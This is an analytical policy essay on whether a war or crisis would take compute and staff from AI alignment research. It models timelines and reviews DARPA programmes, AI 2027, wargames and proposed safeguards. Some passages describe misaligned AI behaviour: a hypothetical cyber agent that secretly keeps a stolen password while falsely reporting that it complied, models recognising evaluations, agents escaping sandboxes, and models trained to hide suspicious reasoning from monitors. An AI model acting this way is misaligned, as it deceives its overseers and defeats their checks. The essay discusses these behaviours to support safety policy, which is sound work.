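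Delaying a release for more tests can lead to more deaths than the tests prevent. In January 2021 about 3,000 Americans a day were dying of covid-19, so another month of vaccine trials would have led to many more deaths. Similarly, a model that finds flaws in the power grid's software can't help prevent an attack that happens while the model is still being tested.

Whether speed is worth the risk depends partly on how much harm each failure does, as a hypothetical example shows. A warning system saves two lives a day, and the army expects to use it 10,000 times during a war. It has passed 3,000 trials without a failure. Running 27,000 more would take a month, in which 60 people would die whom the system could have saved. The extra trials would lower the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, which means at most nine fewer failures over the war. If each failure kills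 one person, the army should use the system now. If each could kill 20, the extra trials might save up to 180 lives, and there is a strong case for waiting.

Whether to use an unfinished model depends mostly on how bad one failure could be. Using a model to summarize intelligence reports is very different from giving an agent access to weapons or the open internet. If a failure could be catastrophic and irreversible, as the atmospheric fire Teller considered would have been, no realistic number of lives saved each day would justify using the model before testing is finished.

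Field use also provides evidence. Laboratory tests rarely include tired operators, broken radio links or an enemy who is trying to fool the system, and people use new tools in ways that testers don't expect. The January strategy calls for feedback from operators "within days not years", which would have helped the Mark 14's crews a great deal. But feedback only helps if somebody collects the reports, believes them and can withdraw the model. The strategy's public text calls for figures on how fast the department deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but not for a count of failures.

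## Whether a crisis would leave more or less time for alignment research

Premise 5 is that alignment research could not make up the time lost to a crisis before AI became dangerous. But a crisis could also slow capabilities research, which would postpone the danger. If both kinds of research stopped for six months and then resumed, alignment researchers would have as much time left as before.

### Four cases

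Suppose that without a crisis, AI would take W months to become able to cause a catastrophe. A crisis lasts T months, during which alignment research runs at *a* times its normal speed and capabilities research at *c* times. Both then return to normal.

Capabilities research makes *c*T months of normal progress during the crisis, so the danger arrives W − *c*T months after the crisis ends. Alignment research gets *a*T months of normal work done during the crisis and W − *c*T months afterwards. The total is

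W + (*a* − *c*)T

Alignment research therefore loses ground only if the crisis slows it more than it slows capabilities research, or speeds it up less. The table shows a six-month crisis that begins two years before AI would have become dangerous.

| Case | Alignment research during the crisis | Capabilities research during the crisis | Months until AI is dangerous | Months of alignment work done by then |
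|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crisis | Normal | Normal | 24 | 24 |
| Both slow | Half speed | Half speed | 27 | 24 |
| Only alignment slows | Half speed | Normal | 24 | 21 |
| Only capabilities research slows | Normal | Half speed | 27 | 27 |
| Both speed up | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 21 | 24 |

Alignment and capabilities research would both slow if a war cut off the supply of new chips, or if a lab met a government order by cutting all its research in proportion. Attacks could also slow both. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, map what a country needs for advanced AI, including chips, electricity, water and skilled workers, and treat each as something a rival could try to degrade. Their model is a set of diagrams without numbers, so it can't be used to estimate the size of the slowdown. If both kinds of research slow equally, the amount of alignment work stays the same, but people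 gain three calendar months for anything agents can't do much faster, such as negotiating a treaty or checking a difficult result.

Alignment research would slow but capabilities research would not if a lab protected its customers and its next model from cuts, or if a government borrowed the people who supervise the alignment agents. The Justice Department's defence of xAI's power supply suggests that officials, too, might want to spare capabilities research.

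If managers took the chips from the largest pool of research compute, only capabilities research would slow. A government might also restrict research it considered dangerous, as one did in 2026 when it asked labs to pause work on mathematics that could break encryption. That request covered only a small part of capabilities research.

Capabilities and alignment research could both speed up in a long war if a government built data centres and paid for research, as the United States did in the 1940s, but they probably wouldn't speed up equally. If capabilities research ran at 1.5 times its normal speed and alignment research at 1.1 times, alignment teams would complete 21.6 months of work before the danger arrived. That is nearly as bad as the case in which alignment research runs at half speed, even though the teams would have more money and chips than ever.

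Whether a crisis left more or less time for alignment research would depend partly on what leaders believed about AI progress. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compares AI that improves gradually as a country spends more on it with AI that improves in sudden jumps. A country that is behind gains little by attacking its rival's data centres if progress is gradual, but it has a much stronger reason to attack first if a jump could give the rival a decisive advantage. The leading country wants to keep its lead in either case. Fear of a jump could therefore lead the trailing country to slow everyone's research and the leading country to speed up its own.

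#### Two complications

If one lab slows down, another may reach the dangerous level first. Suppose the leading American lab runs all its research at half speed for six months, while a foreign rival two months behind it continues as normal. The rival then reaches the dangerous level after 26 months, one month before the American lab would have. By then, the American lab has completed 23 months of alignment work, rather than the 24 shown in the table. So a country with a small lead gains little time by slowing its own capabilities research, unless the crisis slows its rivals too.

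A crisis could also make AI dangerous sooner without speeding up any research. The alignment window, as Carlsmith defines it, depends partly on the precautions people take. An agent with access to weapons or military networks could do far more damage than the same agent in a sandbox. In *Off Target* (2026), the Washington think tank CNAS expects pressure to relax limits on agents' access as models improve, because wider access makes them more useful. If a crisis led armed forces to give agents that access three months earlier, alignment research would lose three months, as much as it would lose by running at half speed for six.

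### Short interruptions and lasting changes

A short crisis by itself would take little time away from alignment research. If the research stopped completely for three weeks, it would lose about 3% of a two-year window. So Premise 5 would be true only if the window were already very short, or if the crisis changed what the labs did afterwards.

A lab could also make up for a longer interruption with a fairly small increase in alignment work. If alignment research alone ran at half speed for six months, it would be three months behind with 18 months left. It could catch up by running a sixth faster for those 18 months. If compute were the only limit, the lab could do this by raising alignment's share of its chips from 5% to a little under 6%.

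Catching up soon becomes impossible as the window gets shorter. If AI would become dangerous in eight months, the same interruption would leave two months to recover three months of work, and alignment research would have to run at two and a half times its normal speed. More chips alone might not make that possible, because some experiments depend on the results of others and people have to check the work.

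A small cut that lasts can do as much harm as a large, short one. Cutting alignment work by one eighth over the whole two years removes three months of it, as much as working at half speed for six months would. A lab might hardly notice the smaller cut. Its managers could restore most of the chips after the crisis, keep a few supervisors on a successful cyber project, and start to treat the smaller alignment team as normal.

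The model also treats every month of alignment work as equally useful, which is doubtful. Gan argues that safety knowledge gained early protects more of what follows, which would make an early interruption worse. But agents should get more done in a month as they improve, so an interruption in 2026 might set alignment research back less than the same interruption in 2028. Some alignment research may also be possible only on models close to the dangerous ones. If so, a pause in capabilities research would be most valuable late in the window, when rivals might be least willing to accept one.

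### Whether armed forces would pay for alignment

The main reason to doubt that a crisis would leave much less time for alignment research is that armed forces need AI they can depend on. A commander won't give an agent control of an important operation without trusting it. If alignment makes agents trustworthy, the military has a strong reason to fund it, and that reason grows stronger as the military relies more on AI.

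*Off Target*, by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu, makes this case in detail. They argue that for most of AI's history, models were not capable enough to plan an operation or run a cyber campaign alone, so nobody had to decide whether to trust them with such work. As models become more capable, a lack of trust will increasingly limit what armed forces can do with them. The most valuable uses, such as long operations without supervision and automated research, are also those where a badly aligned model could do the most harm. A country that could rely on its AI would therefore have an advantage over one that could not.

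The Pentagon also has some understanding of what alignment means. According to CNAS, the lexicon of the Pentagon's AI office defines it in terms of whether a model's behaviour represents human preferences or values.

Armed forces do need dependable AI, but they may not pay for the alignment research it requires. A misaligned model can do well in testing, so a commander who has only seen it succeed has little reason to spend money on a problem that has not appeared. Labs also have a commercial reason to make models trustworthy, but Withers and colleagues still expect them to underinvest in alignment, because they are competing for customers and it is hard to take staff and chips away from the next release. Withers and colleagues ask federal research agencies to pay for the work labs neglect, which would be unnecessary if demand for dependable AI were enough to get it done.

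Alignment research that the Pentagon commissions during a crisis will probably produce results only after the crisis is over. Officials who need a model that week can limit what it can do, require a person to approve its actions, or accept the risk. A long war would give them more time for alignment research, and failures in the field would give them a reason to pursue it.

### Mission assurance and alignment

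Mission assurance involves testing whether a system does what its military user needs, when it is needed. A system can pass all of these tests and still be misaligned. Alignment research is the study of what the system is trying to do, including in situations that nobody has tested.

A cyber agent could succeed in 3,000 trials without showing whether it has learned to do what its commander wants. In each trial, it might attack only the networks on its list, report what it found and stop whenever its commander told it to. But if the commander also wanted it to keep its hidden access to those networks for later use in every trial, an agent that had instead learned to keep its access, and to obey orders that don't threaten that access, would behave the same way.

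Then the two countries agree to a ceasefire, and the commander orders the agent to remove all its access. The first agent does so, but the second might keep one stolen password and report that it has finished. The army cannot tell from three thousand successes which agent it has, because none of the trials made the two aims conflict.

Testers should add a ceasefire to the trials. But they can't anticipate every situation, and an agent that recognises a test might behave well in it. CNAS reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test in more than 80% of some misalignment evaluations, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor.

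Researchers have seen this kind of mistake in a much simpler system, an agent trained to reach a coin that was always at the far right of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. This agent wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Withers and colleagues are more worried about models that understand what their operators want and could hide that their own goals are different.

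Older military failures were easier to fix once they were found. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot missile battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers could trace the error through the program and correct it, but nobody can read a large AI model's aims from its code in the same way. More capability also helps when a system is unreliable, but it can make a misaligned system worse, since a targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong things will find more of them as it improves.

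#### How far Memorandum 11 covers alignment

The White House used four technical terms in Memorandum 11, and the cyber agent would easily meet some of their definitions. Reliability means that a system can "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", and the agent did so 3,000 times. Robustness means that a system maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including ones its designers did not intend. The agent could be very robust, since its hacking might work just as well after the ceasefire as before.

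Controllability, the ability to monitor and correct a system, comes closer to being enough. It would work if the monitors noticed the hidden password, but if the agent concealed it well, its operators would not know there was anything to correct.

Steerability is the closest of the four to alignment. The memorandum defines it as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives. A lab that could do this reliably and show that it had worked would have solved much of the alignment problem. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum "does emphasize the right things about testing, steerability, and controllability".

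Agencies have a lot of freedom in how they follow the memorandum, though. They must give priority to research on all four qualities "in fulfillment of mission requirements, including constitutional protections". An official could satisfy this by making an agent more reliable at its present job, without studying what goals a much more capable successor might have. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI, due for internal review by October 3. If those methods cover hidden aims, they could do more for alignment than the definitions.

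### DARPA's research on dependable AI

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, already funds work on dependable AI. Some of its programmes would help with alignment more than others.

DARPA's SABER programme tests whether battlefield AI can withstand enemy attack. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes language models from the programme's scope. SABER concentrates on discriminative AI systems, which sort things into categories, such as those that recognise tanks in images. This work is useful to an army but has little to do with the aims of a research agent.

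CLARA, another programme, aims to produce AI whose conclusions people can verify and understand. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) bases assurance on "automated logical proofs" and building blocks that experts have vetted. A proof is stronger evidence than any number of trials if someone can state precisely what to prove, but nobody can yet do that for the claim that a large language model has good aims. AIQ, a third programme, combines theory with experiments to work out when an AI system's performance can be guaranteed. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that the company won a $3.7 million contract to test and evaluate AI for AIQ.

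AI Forge overlaps with alignment research much more. DARPA runs it with the National Science Foundation and CAISI, and universities are to do the research with access to frontier companies' models and compute. In January 2026 eight AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies met to agree on the problems. The resulting list, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), contains 15 research challenges, and several could have come from an alignment team:

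- Models should recognise when they are unsure and ask a person for guidance when the stakes are high. Goal misgeneralization is one of the failures this is meant to prevent.
- Sandboxes should hold an agent safely even if it can't be trusted.
- Tests should predict how an agent will behave in service, even if it learns to recognise tests. They should also look for deception and estimate the risk of rare catastrophes.
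- People should be able to evaluate research by AI systems that know more than they do, which is a form of scalable oversight.

The programme's second list adds a challenge called "Control Autonomous R&D and Experimentation", according to GovSignals, the company that hosts the forum's website. A lab would need the same kind of control to use AI research agents safely for alignment.

Some alignment researchers have welcomed the programme. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, calls it a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use. Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge, argues that national security needs "verifiable trust under fire" and that the market will not provide it on its own (Marge (2026)). A government could fund this work without caring about the distant future, because the same agents could fail it next year.

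#### The size of the programme

Universities are interested in AI Forge, and DARPA's *AI Forge* page lists nearly 130 responses to its request for information. But the projects are small. According to a DARPA notice, the agency expects to award several grants of between $750,000 and $3 million or more, each for up to a year. Anthropic's safety work cost about $200 million in the second quarter of 2026, based on the rough estimate that it used 3.6% of the company's compute. That is as much as 67 projects of $3 million. This comparison may understate the size of the AI Forge projects, because the grants may not include the value of the compute that companies provide.

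Most of the projects may not have started. The counters on GovSignals' undated page *About AI Forge* show 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes.

Government money of this kind would have to grow enormously to keep alignment research level with capabilities research in a long war, but it could still have a large effect in neglected areas. The agents in the April study of weak-to-strong supervision cost about $18,000, so $3 million would pay for the agents in more than 160 similar studies, if enough people were available to design them and check the results.

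#### Where military needs and alignment conflict

Military customers may want model behavior that makes alignment harder. Labs usually train models to be honest and avoid harm, while soldiers and spies have to keep secrets, deceive enemies and sometimes use force. Withers and colleagues point out that a military model would have to do these things when someone with authority ordered it to, without carrying the habits into other work. Solving that problem would help alignment research, but failing to solve it could produce a model that is good at deception and has no clear limits on whom it may deceive.

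Another example on DARPA's list is AI systems that keep learning from new data while in use, which would help them adapt to an enemy's tactics. Continual learning would also let an enemy corrupt them gradually, and it could change their behaviour after testing. DARPA takes the position that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to make it secure. A lab concerned only with alignment might do without such a system.

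A badly designed purchasing rule could also make matters worse. Developers sometimes catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning. If the Pentagon rejected every model whose reasoning contained something suspicious, labs would have a reason to train models to leave suspicious content out of their reasoning. Those models would pass the Pentagon's check, even though their aims might be no better.

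### What scenarios and games suggest

No great-power crisis has yet involved AI research agents, so several writers have imagined one and others have played one out as a game. These exercises organise expert judgement and can reveal consequences that a reader had overlooked, but they are not evidence of how likely any outcome is. None of the senior national security figures Pruet and colleagues interviewed was confident they could predict the future of AI and security.

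#### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicts that the US government will take charge of frontier AI development by 2027 or 2028, as its military importance becomes obvious. It also predicts that by then AI will be automating AI research and compressing years of progress into months. Aschenbrenner expects this to be very dangerous but thinks alignment is solvable, with automated researchers doing much of the work. He argues that labs should be ready to give a large part of their compute to alignment research during this period.

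The essay therefore counts more against premise 5 than for it. A government with a lead of one or two years could spend an extra six months on alignment at the critical moment. In the model above, stopping capabilities research for six months while alignment research continued would add six months of alignment work. A government with a lead of only one or two months could not pause that long without letting its rival pass it.

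Alignment research would then gain time only if leaders chose to use their lead that way. A government that had just mobilized because it feared losing to China might not believe its lead was safe, or might want to use it for weapons. Aschenbrenner presents the pause as something a leading country could do without losing its lead, but doesn't show that it would choose to.

#### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The Pentagon hires OpenBrain early on for cyber work and research, but bureaucracy slows the process. China steals one of the company's best models, and the United States responds with cyberattacks on the leading Chinese lab. Meanwhile, OpenBrain's agents speed up its capabilities research.

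OpenBrain later finds evidence that its newest model is misaligned. An oversight committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to keep using it, and the story has two endings. In one, the committee votes six to four to continue, largely because China is close behind, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it votes six to four to slow down. OpenBrain then brings in outside alignment researchers and builds a model whose reasoning people can follow. The president also uses the Defense Production Act to move other American labs' compute to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

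Military missions take very little from alignment research in either ending. In the first, the damage comes from leaders' fear of a rival, which makes them unwilling to slow capabilities research even when they have good reason to. In the second, mobilization helps because it gives the leading company more chips and a larger lead. Both endings suggest that the decision whether to slow capabilities research matters more than how many agents are assigned to cyber work.

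The authors have changed their timing estimates. Kokotajlo already expected a date somewhat later than 2027 when the scenario came out, and by November 2025 he was saying around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. AI progressed so quickly in 2026 that this estimate may be out of date too. Later dates would give a lab more time to recover from an interruption, but they don't change the story's account of how leaders would behave. If Lifland, another author, is right that a slowdown would have to last many years, the few months gained in the second ending may not be enough.

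#### The Intelligence Rising games

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about competition to build advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) presents three facilitators' reflections on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total.

Players form four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among technologies on a chart, some of which depend on others. Teams decide without knowing what the others are doing, and a facilitator then works out the results. The game tracks each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength.

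The game's rules make teams divide their effort between kinds of research, so more for one leaves less for another. In a preprint, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report that players lost data centres, talented staff and safety research in wars, and that wars rewarded those who rushed. No team delayed deploying a system over safety concerns. Shocks to the chip supply slowed AI development but did not stop it.

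Those outcomes resemble the case in which both kinds of research slow, with alignment research possibly slowing more. They are some evidence, because the same patterns came up with many different players. But the 43 games are not independent observations of a crisis, since the findings are the recollections of three facilitators, who also decided what happened when players' actions conflicted. The facilitators designed the game partly to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI. Players had a few hours and nothing to lose, whereas a real president would have advisers, voters and far more than two possible actions. The games also ended before AI agents could do most of the research described in earlier sections.

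Both scenarios and the games are mostly about competition over AI itself. None is a careful study of what would happen if an army borrowed a lab's alignment agents for six months, so they offer little help in estimating the displacement share. They do give a reason to think that a crisis would make leaders reluctant to slow capabilities research, and only such a slowdown would leave more time for alignment research.

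### Whether security arguments weaken safety rules

Some critics think the harm begins long before a crisis, when governments and companies start to describe AI as a national contest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a belief that countries must give up safety rules to win. On this view, every month gained adds more to national security than oversight would add by reducing risk. Abiri finds the same argument in the United States and China, and each country's haste strengthens the case for haste in the other.

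The belief holds only if deregulation would create a lasting lead, rules would substantially slow companies, and the extra speed would make the country safer. Abiri rejects all three claims in the article. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a lead gained by dropping safety rules might soon disappear while the danger remained.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a leaderboard where people compare chatbots' replies. Two models can seem equally good in conversation but differ greatly at hacking or research. A short lead might therefore matter a good deal in a war, as the Zero Energy results suggest, even if Abiri is right that it would not last.

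*Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024) makes a similar criticism of *Situational Awareness*. It argues that calling AI a race for national survival makes such a race more likely, because governments that believe the claim will act on it. It draws on the work of the political scientist Nathan Sears, who found that 20th-century governments failed to remove threats to human survival when they treated those threats as matters of national security instead of dangers to humanity as a whole.

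If these critics are right, asking the Pentagon to fund alignment could backfire, because the request relies on the same argument about military advantage that makes officials want fewer rules. A larger alignment budget would not help much if the same argument also led the government to speed up capabilities research more than alignment research.

Commentators disagree about whether US AI policy became more cautious in 2026. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the June executive order and Memorandum 11 as a turn towards caution after the Trump administration had left AI companies fairly free. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), reads the memorandum in the opposite way, saying that it pays only "lip service" to civil liberties and the law.

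Both readings have some support, because the government has loosened some rules and tightened others. It has told the Pentagon to put new models into service within 30 days of release, but it has also restricted who may use the most capable hacking models. Those restrictions count against the claim that concern about security always weakens restrictions, but they were meant to keep dangerous abilities away from enemies and criminals. A lab could comply with all of them and continue its capabilities research at full speed, so they would give alignment researchers no extra time.

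## Ways to keep alignment research and testing going in a crisis

An alignment team that loses its chips or supervisors in a crisis will probably lose them in the first few days, before anyone has time to negotiate. Five safeguards could help, but they have to be in place beforehand: a reserved minimum of compute, a list of protected staff and projects, a short set of tests that nobody may waive, automatic expiry of emergency arrangements, and separate computers for the government's work.

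### A reserved minimum of compute

A lab could promise alignment research a minimum amount of compute. The minimum should be a share of the lab's chips or a fixed number of chips, whichever is larger. A fixed number alone would become trivial as the lab grew, as would have happened with OpenAI's 20% pledge, which covered only the compute it had secured by July 2023. If the lab promised only a share, alignment research would lose compute whenever a government took some of the chips.

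Exempting alignment research from compute cuts would take very little extra compute from other teams. If a lab has 100 units of compute, five of them used for alignment research, and has to give up 20, an equal cut takes 20% from every team. If alignment research keeps its five units, the other teams give up 20 of their 95, or about 21%.

Executives could quickly break a voluntary promise to reserve chips for alignment research. A contract with an outside body would be harder to break, but a priority order under the Defense Production Act takes precedence over ordinary contracts, so the lab's cloud supplier might still have to hand over the chips. The government could avoid this by buying the alignment research itself. IFP wants CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to sign contracts with labs that would subsidise compute for their alignment teams. IFP doesn't suggest giving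 these contracts a priority rating, but if they had one, the alignment team's claim on the chips would rank equally with most military orders, though behind the few programmes with the highest rating.

A lab could also keep the reserve but count other work as alignment research, such as a search for flaws in the power grid's software. IFP describes devices that would record a data centre's power use and infer what kind of job it is running. These might distinguish training from serving customers, but an alignment experiment and a capabilities experiment can look the same from outside. Someone would have to read a small sample of the experiments. If a tenth of the jobs in the reserve were mislabelled, a reviewer who picked 50 at random would have a 99.5% chance of picking at least one mislabelled job (1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 0.995). The reviewer would still have to recognise it, and would need a security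 clearance if the lab was doing secret work.

### Protected staff and projects

Governments have kept scientists out of military service before. The British physicist Henry Moseley died at Gallipoli in 1915, aged 27, and for decades scientists cited his death as a reason to keep researchers away from the front. In January 1939, before the Second World War began, Britain published a schedule of reserved occupations, which exempted men above certain ages in listed jobs from military service.

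The United States made exemptions harder to get. Its 1940 draft law banned deferments for whole occupations, so employers had to persuade local boards that each man was necessary. In 1944, when the army was short of young men, the government ended most occupational deferments for those under 26. Vannevar Bush's *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945) estimated that about 150,000 fewer students had earned bachelor's degrees in science and technology because of the war.

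These exemptions kept many scientists in laboratories, but not on their own research. A physicist working on radar had a much better claim to a deferment than one studying cosmic rays. An exemption list for AI labs should therefore name projects as well as people, and limit how many members of each team the government may borrow.

Such a list would help managers refuse a casual request, but it would be less help against a president's personal appeal. It also couldn't stop researchers from volunteering, as many scientists did in the 1940s.

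### Experts the government could call on instead

Officials will ask the labs for fewer people if they have experts of their own to call. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, which LawAI, the Institute for Law and AI, publishes on its website, describes seven crises in which the US government might need outside experts within days or weeks:

- A company's model works out secrets about US spy satellites from public information.
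- A military warning system raises false alarms and hides its reasoning.
- A hostile state triggers a hidden fault in a model that protects the power grid.
- An American cyber-espionage agent escapes during a test and spreads across the internet.
- Hackers steal a model that is good at biological design and publish it.
- Someone tricks a commercial model into helping to create a new pathogen.
- A drug company's agent designs a poison and tries to have people put it in a reservoir.

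The report also says that all seven crises would require people who evaluate models, and six would require specialists in foundational safety research. Many of these people work on alignment at frontier labs, so a plan to bring experts into government could itself take staff from alignment research.

Federal agencies have three fairly quick ways to hire such experts. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an employer can lend staff and share the cost, but for-profit companies are ineligible. Company employees can serve as temporary experts or consultants, but they may not do work that regular staff already do. Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal hiring rules, allows a wider range of work but no cost sharing. All three routinely take three to six months. A top-secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes at least six months and is open only to US citizens.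 Most of these people would arrive after a 90-day crisis had ended.

LawAI's most ambitious remedy is a national AI reserve corps, similar to the talent reserve in Memorandum 11. Members would get clearances in advance, train together perhaps twice a year and serve for up to 130 days a year. A cheaper option is a "zero-hour" contract, under which an agency keeps an expert on call and pays only for hours worked. Agencies could also add clauses to existing contracts allowing them to redirect contractors who already have clearances.

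A reserve's ability to protect alignment research would depend on who joined it. The government could recruit mainly from federally funded research centres such as MITRE and RAND, where more people have security clearances, and take no more than a tenth of any lab's alignment team. LawAI doesn't propose such a limit, but it expects employers to resist lending staff who become more valuable to them in a crisis.

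The government should sometimes be able to borrow alignment researchers anyway. If an AI agent has escaped and is copying itself, they may be the people best able to stop it, and they would learn a great deal from trying. There is much less reason to borrow them for an attack on a foreign network.

### Tests that nobody may waive

The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive any testing requirement that isn't in law, so Congress would have to write the minimum tests into a statute. The list should be short, because officials would look for a way around tests that took three months. A reasonable minimum would check whether a model stops when told to, whether it tries to leave its sandbox, and whether it behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching. Testers should also confirm that the military is installing the version they examined. Labs could probably finish most of this in days.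 A named official could waive any other test, but would have to sign a statement of the reasons and answer to Congress if the model failed.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes much stricter controls for a project in which the US government develops the most advanced AI itself. Developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use. A civilian board of technical experts would then have to approve the next step by a supermajority. It would vote before and after a model's main training, before any internal use, and before wider access. An act of Congress would make the board's decisions binding. Even junior technical staff could halt a training run, though they might have to justify it within the hour.

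Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that it may not yet be possible to make a sound safety case for very advanced models, so the board would probably impose long pauses. A president who feared losing a war would be under great pressure to abolish the board. Minimum tests that take three days would provide less safety but are more likely to be kept.

#### The October 2026 Senate bill

A bill from senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights, and whether their models have evaded safeguards or acted without prompting (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies would have to confirm this information at least every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to report a security incident such as stolen weights, and seven days to report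 a serious flaw or worrying behaviour.

These reports could warn officials about a dangerous model, but Vincent describes no provision in the bill that requires a particular test or stops the military from using a model that fails one. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reports that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked for more the following week, urging the administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory.

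There is no public sign that the Banks–Gillibrand bill has become law. Its best chance may be the annual defence authorisation act, and Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes Banks's reporting requirement as part of that act. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published a related amendment that would have the Pentagon give AI contractors voluntary guidance on insider threats. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the act by mid-October. Even if Congress enacted the bill in December, the Pentagon would have 180 days to write the rules, so they might not exist until June 2027.

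### Emergency arrangements that expire

An expiry date is meant to stop an emergency arrangement from continuing just because nobody cancels it. It works poorly if the people who benefit from the arrangement can renew it themselves. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. By contrast, Congress has to vote to renew the Defense Production Act, which lapsed even during the Gulf War.

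Another Gillibrand bill, introduced in June, has the weaker kind of expiry. It would regulate the Pentagon's use of AI for domestic surveillance, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech bills of the week* (2026). PolicyRisk's summary of the bill says authorisations would expire after three years unless the defense secretary renewed them and certified compliance. The secretary would therefore decide whether their own department could continue the authorised uses.

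Requiring Congress to vote on renewing a measure doesn't guarantee that the measure will end either. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats. A stopgap measure keeps the protections in force until December 11, and the industry groups want them to last until 2035.

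A sensible limit on diverting a lab's chips and staff to government work would be 30 days. They would then return to alignment research unless the lab's board and a named official both signed a list of what the government was keeping and why. The board and the official would probably sign while the fighting continued. The rule would matter most after a ceasefire, when the chips would go back by default unless both decided otherwise.

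### Separate government compute

If the government had enough chips of its own, it could start urgent military or cyber work without taking any from a lab's research. Officials would have little reason to override this safeguard, because it would give them the computing power they want. They could still take a lab's chips, and in a long war they probably would.

A large data centre takes years to build, and nobody wants to leave expensive chips idle until a war. The government could lend the chips to university alignment researchers in peacetime, but those researchers would then be the first to lose them in a crisis.

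A quicker option would be to pay commercial customers in advance for the right to interrupt their computing, as electricity companies pay factories to shut down when power is short. A cloud company could sell the government a claim on chips that normally make advertisements or videos. Officials would have to secure those machines and arrange for copies of the models beforehand. Even then, the government might ask the labs for supervisors.

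### Plans for shifting resources towards safety

IFP proposes a shift in the opposite direction from the one a crisis would cause. Experts would set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes too risky. If a lab crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers, making models safer, or helping society withstand attacks and accidents. CAISI would write guidelines in advance on how to divide resources between capabilities and alignment research and keep companies commercially viable during the move. IFP wants the guidelines ready but doesn't ask anyone to commit to them yet.

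This could increase alignment research while slowing capabilities research, but it has two weaknesses in a war scare. The trigger is dangerous progress in AI, so a naval clash wouldn't set it off. IFP also counts better cyber defence as a good use of the resources, so a lab could comply by moving all of them to protecting networks and adding nothing for alignment. CAISI could prevent this by setting a minimum for alignment research in the guidelines.

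Hastings-Woodhouse wants the government to prepare for five crises, in as much detail as the United States once planned for nuclear war:

- The project has to pause because its AI is too dangerous.
- A nuclear-armed rival threatens to attack because the project is close to success.
- China develops human-level AI first, or is about to.
- A foreign state steals the model's weights.
- A group inside the project tries to seize power.

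The paper covers the pause in the most detail, and says that the United States should then tell China, offer evidence of the danger and seek a treaty. None of the five is a war over something else in which generals want the project's agents, but some of the paper's other proposals would help in such a war. A separate office would estimate China's progress, so that developers couldn't exaggerate it to justify haste. Safety teams would also keep a list of research for AI agents to do, which would make the research easier to restart after an interruption.

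### Defeat and unmatched restraint

A government that expects to lose a war will break almost any promise, so none of these safeguards would stop it from taking the chips used for alignment research. But alignment research has so few chips that taking them would rarely prevent defeat. The safeguards are more useful early in a crisis or in a limited war, when managers take whatever is easiest to move and a written rule gives them a reason to take from other work instead.

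A rival country may adopt no safeguards, but a lab would still lose little ground by adopting the less demanding ones. If a lab's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, reserving 4% of it for alignment research sets the lab back about 16 days, even if that research has no military value. Minimum tests add a few more days.

Slowing capabilities research is much harder for one country to do alone. IFP estimates that Chinese and open models are around eight months behind the frontier, so a long American pause could use up the lead. Each side would want proof that the other had slowed too, and by IFP's count barely 50 people worldwide work on the technology to verify that.

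### A 90-day crisis

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute, five of which go to alignment research, and 20 people who supervise its alignment agents. It has reserved four units for alignment and agreed to lend the government at most two supervisors. Whichever is scarcer, compute or supervisors, limits the pace of alignment work.

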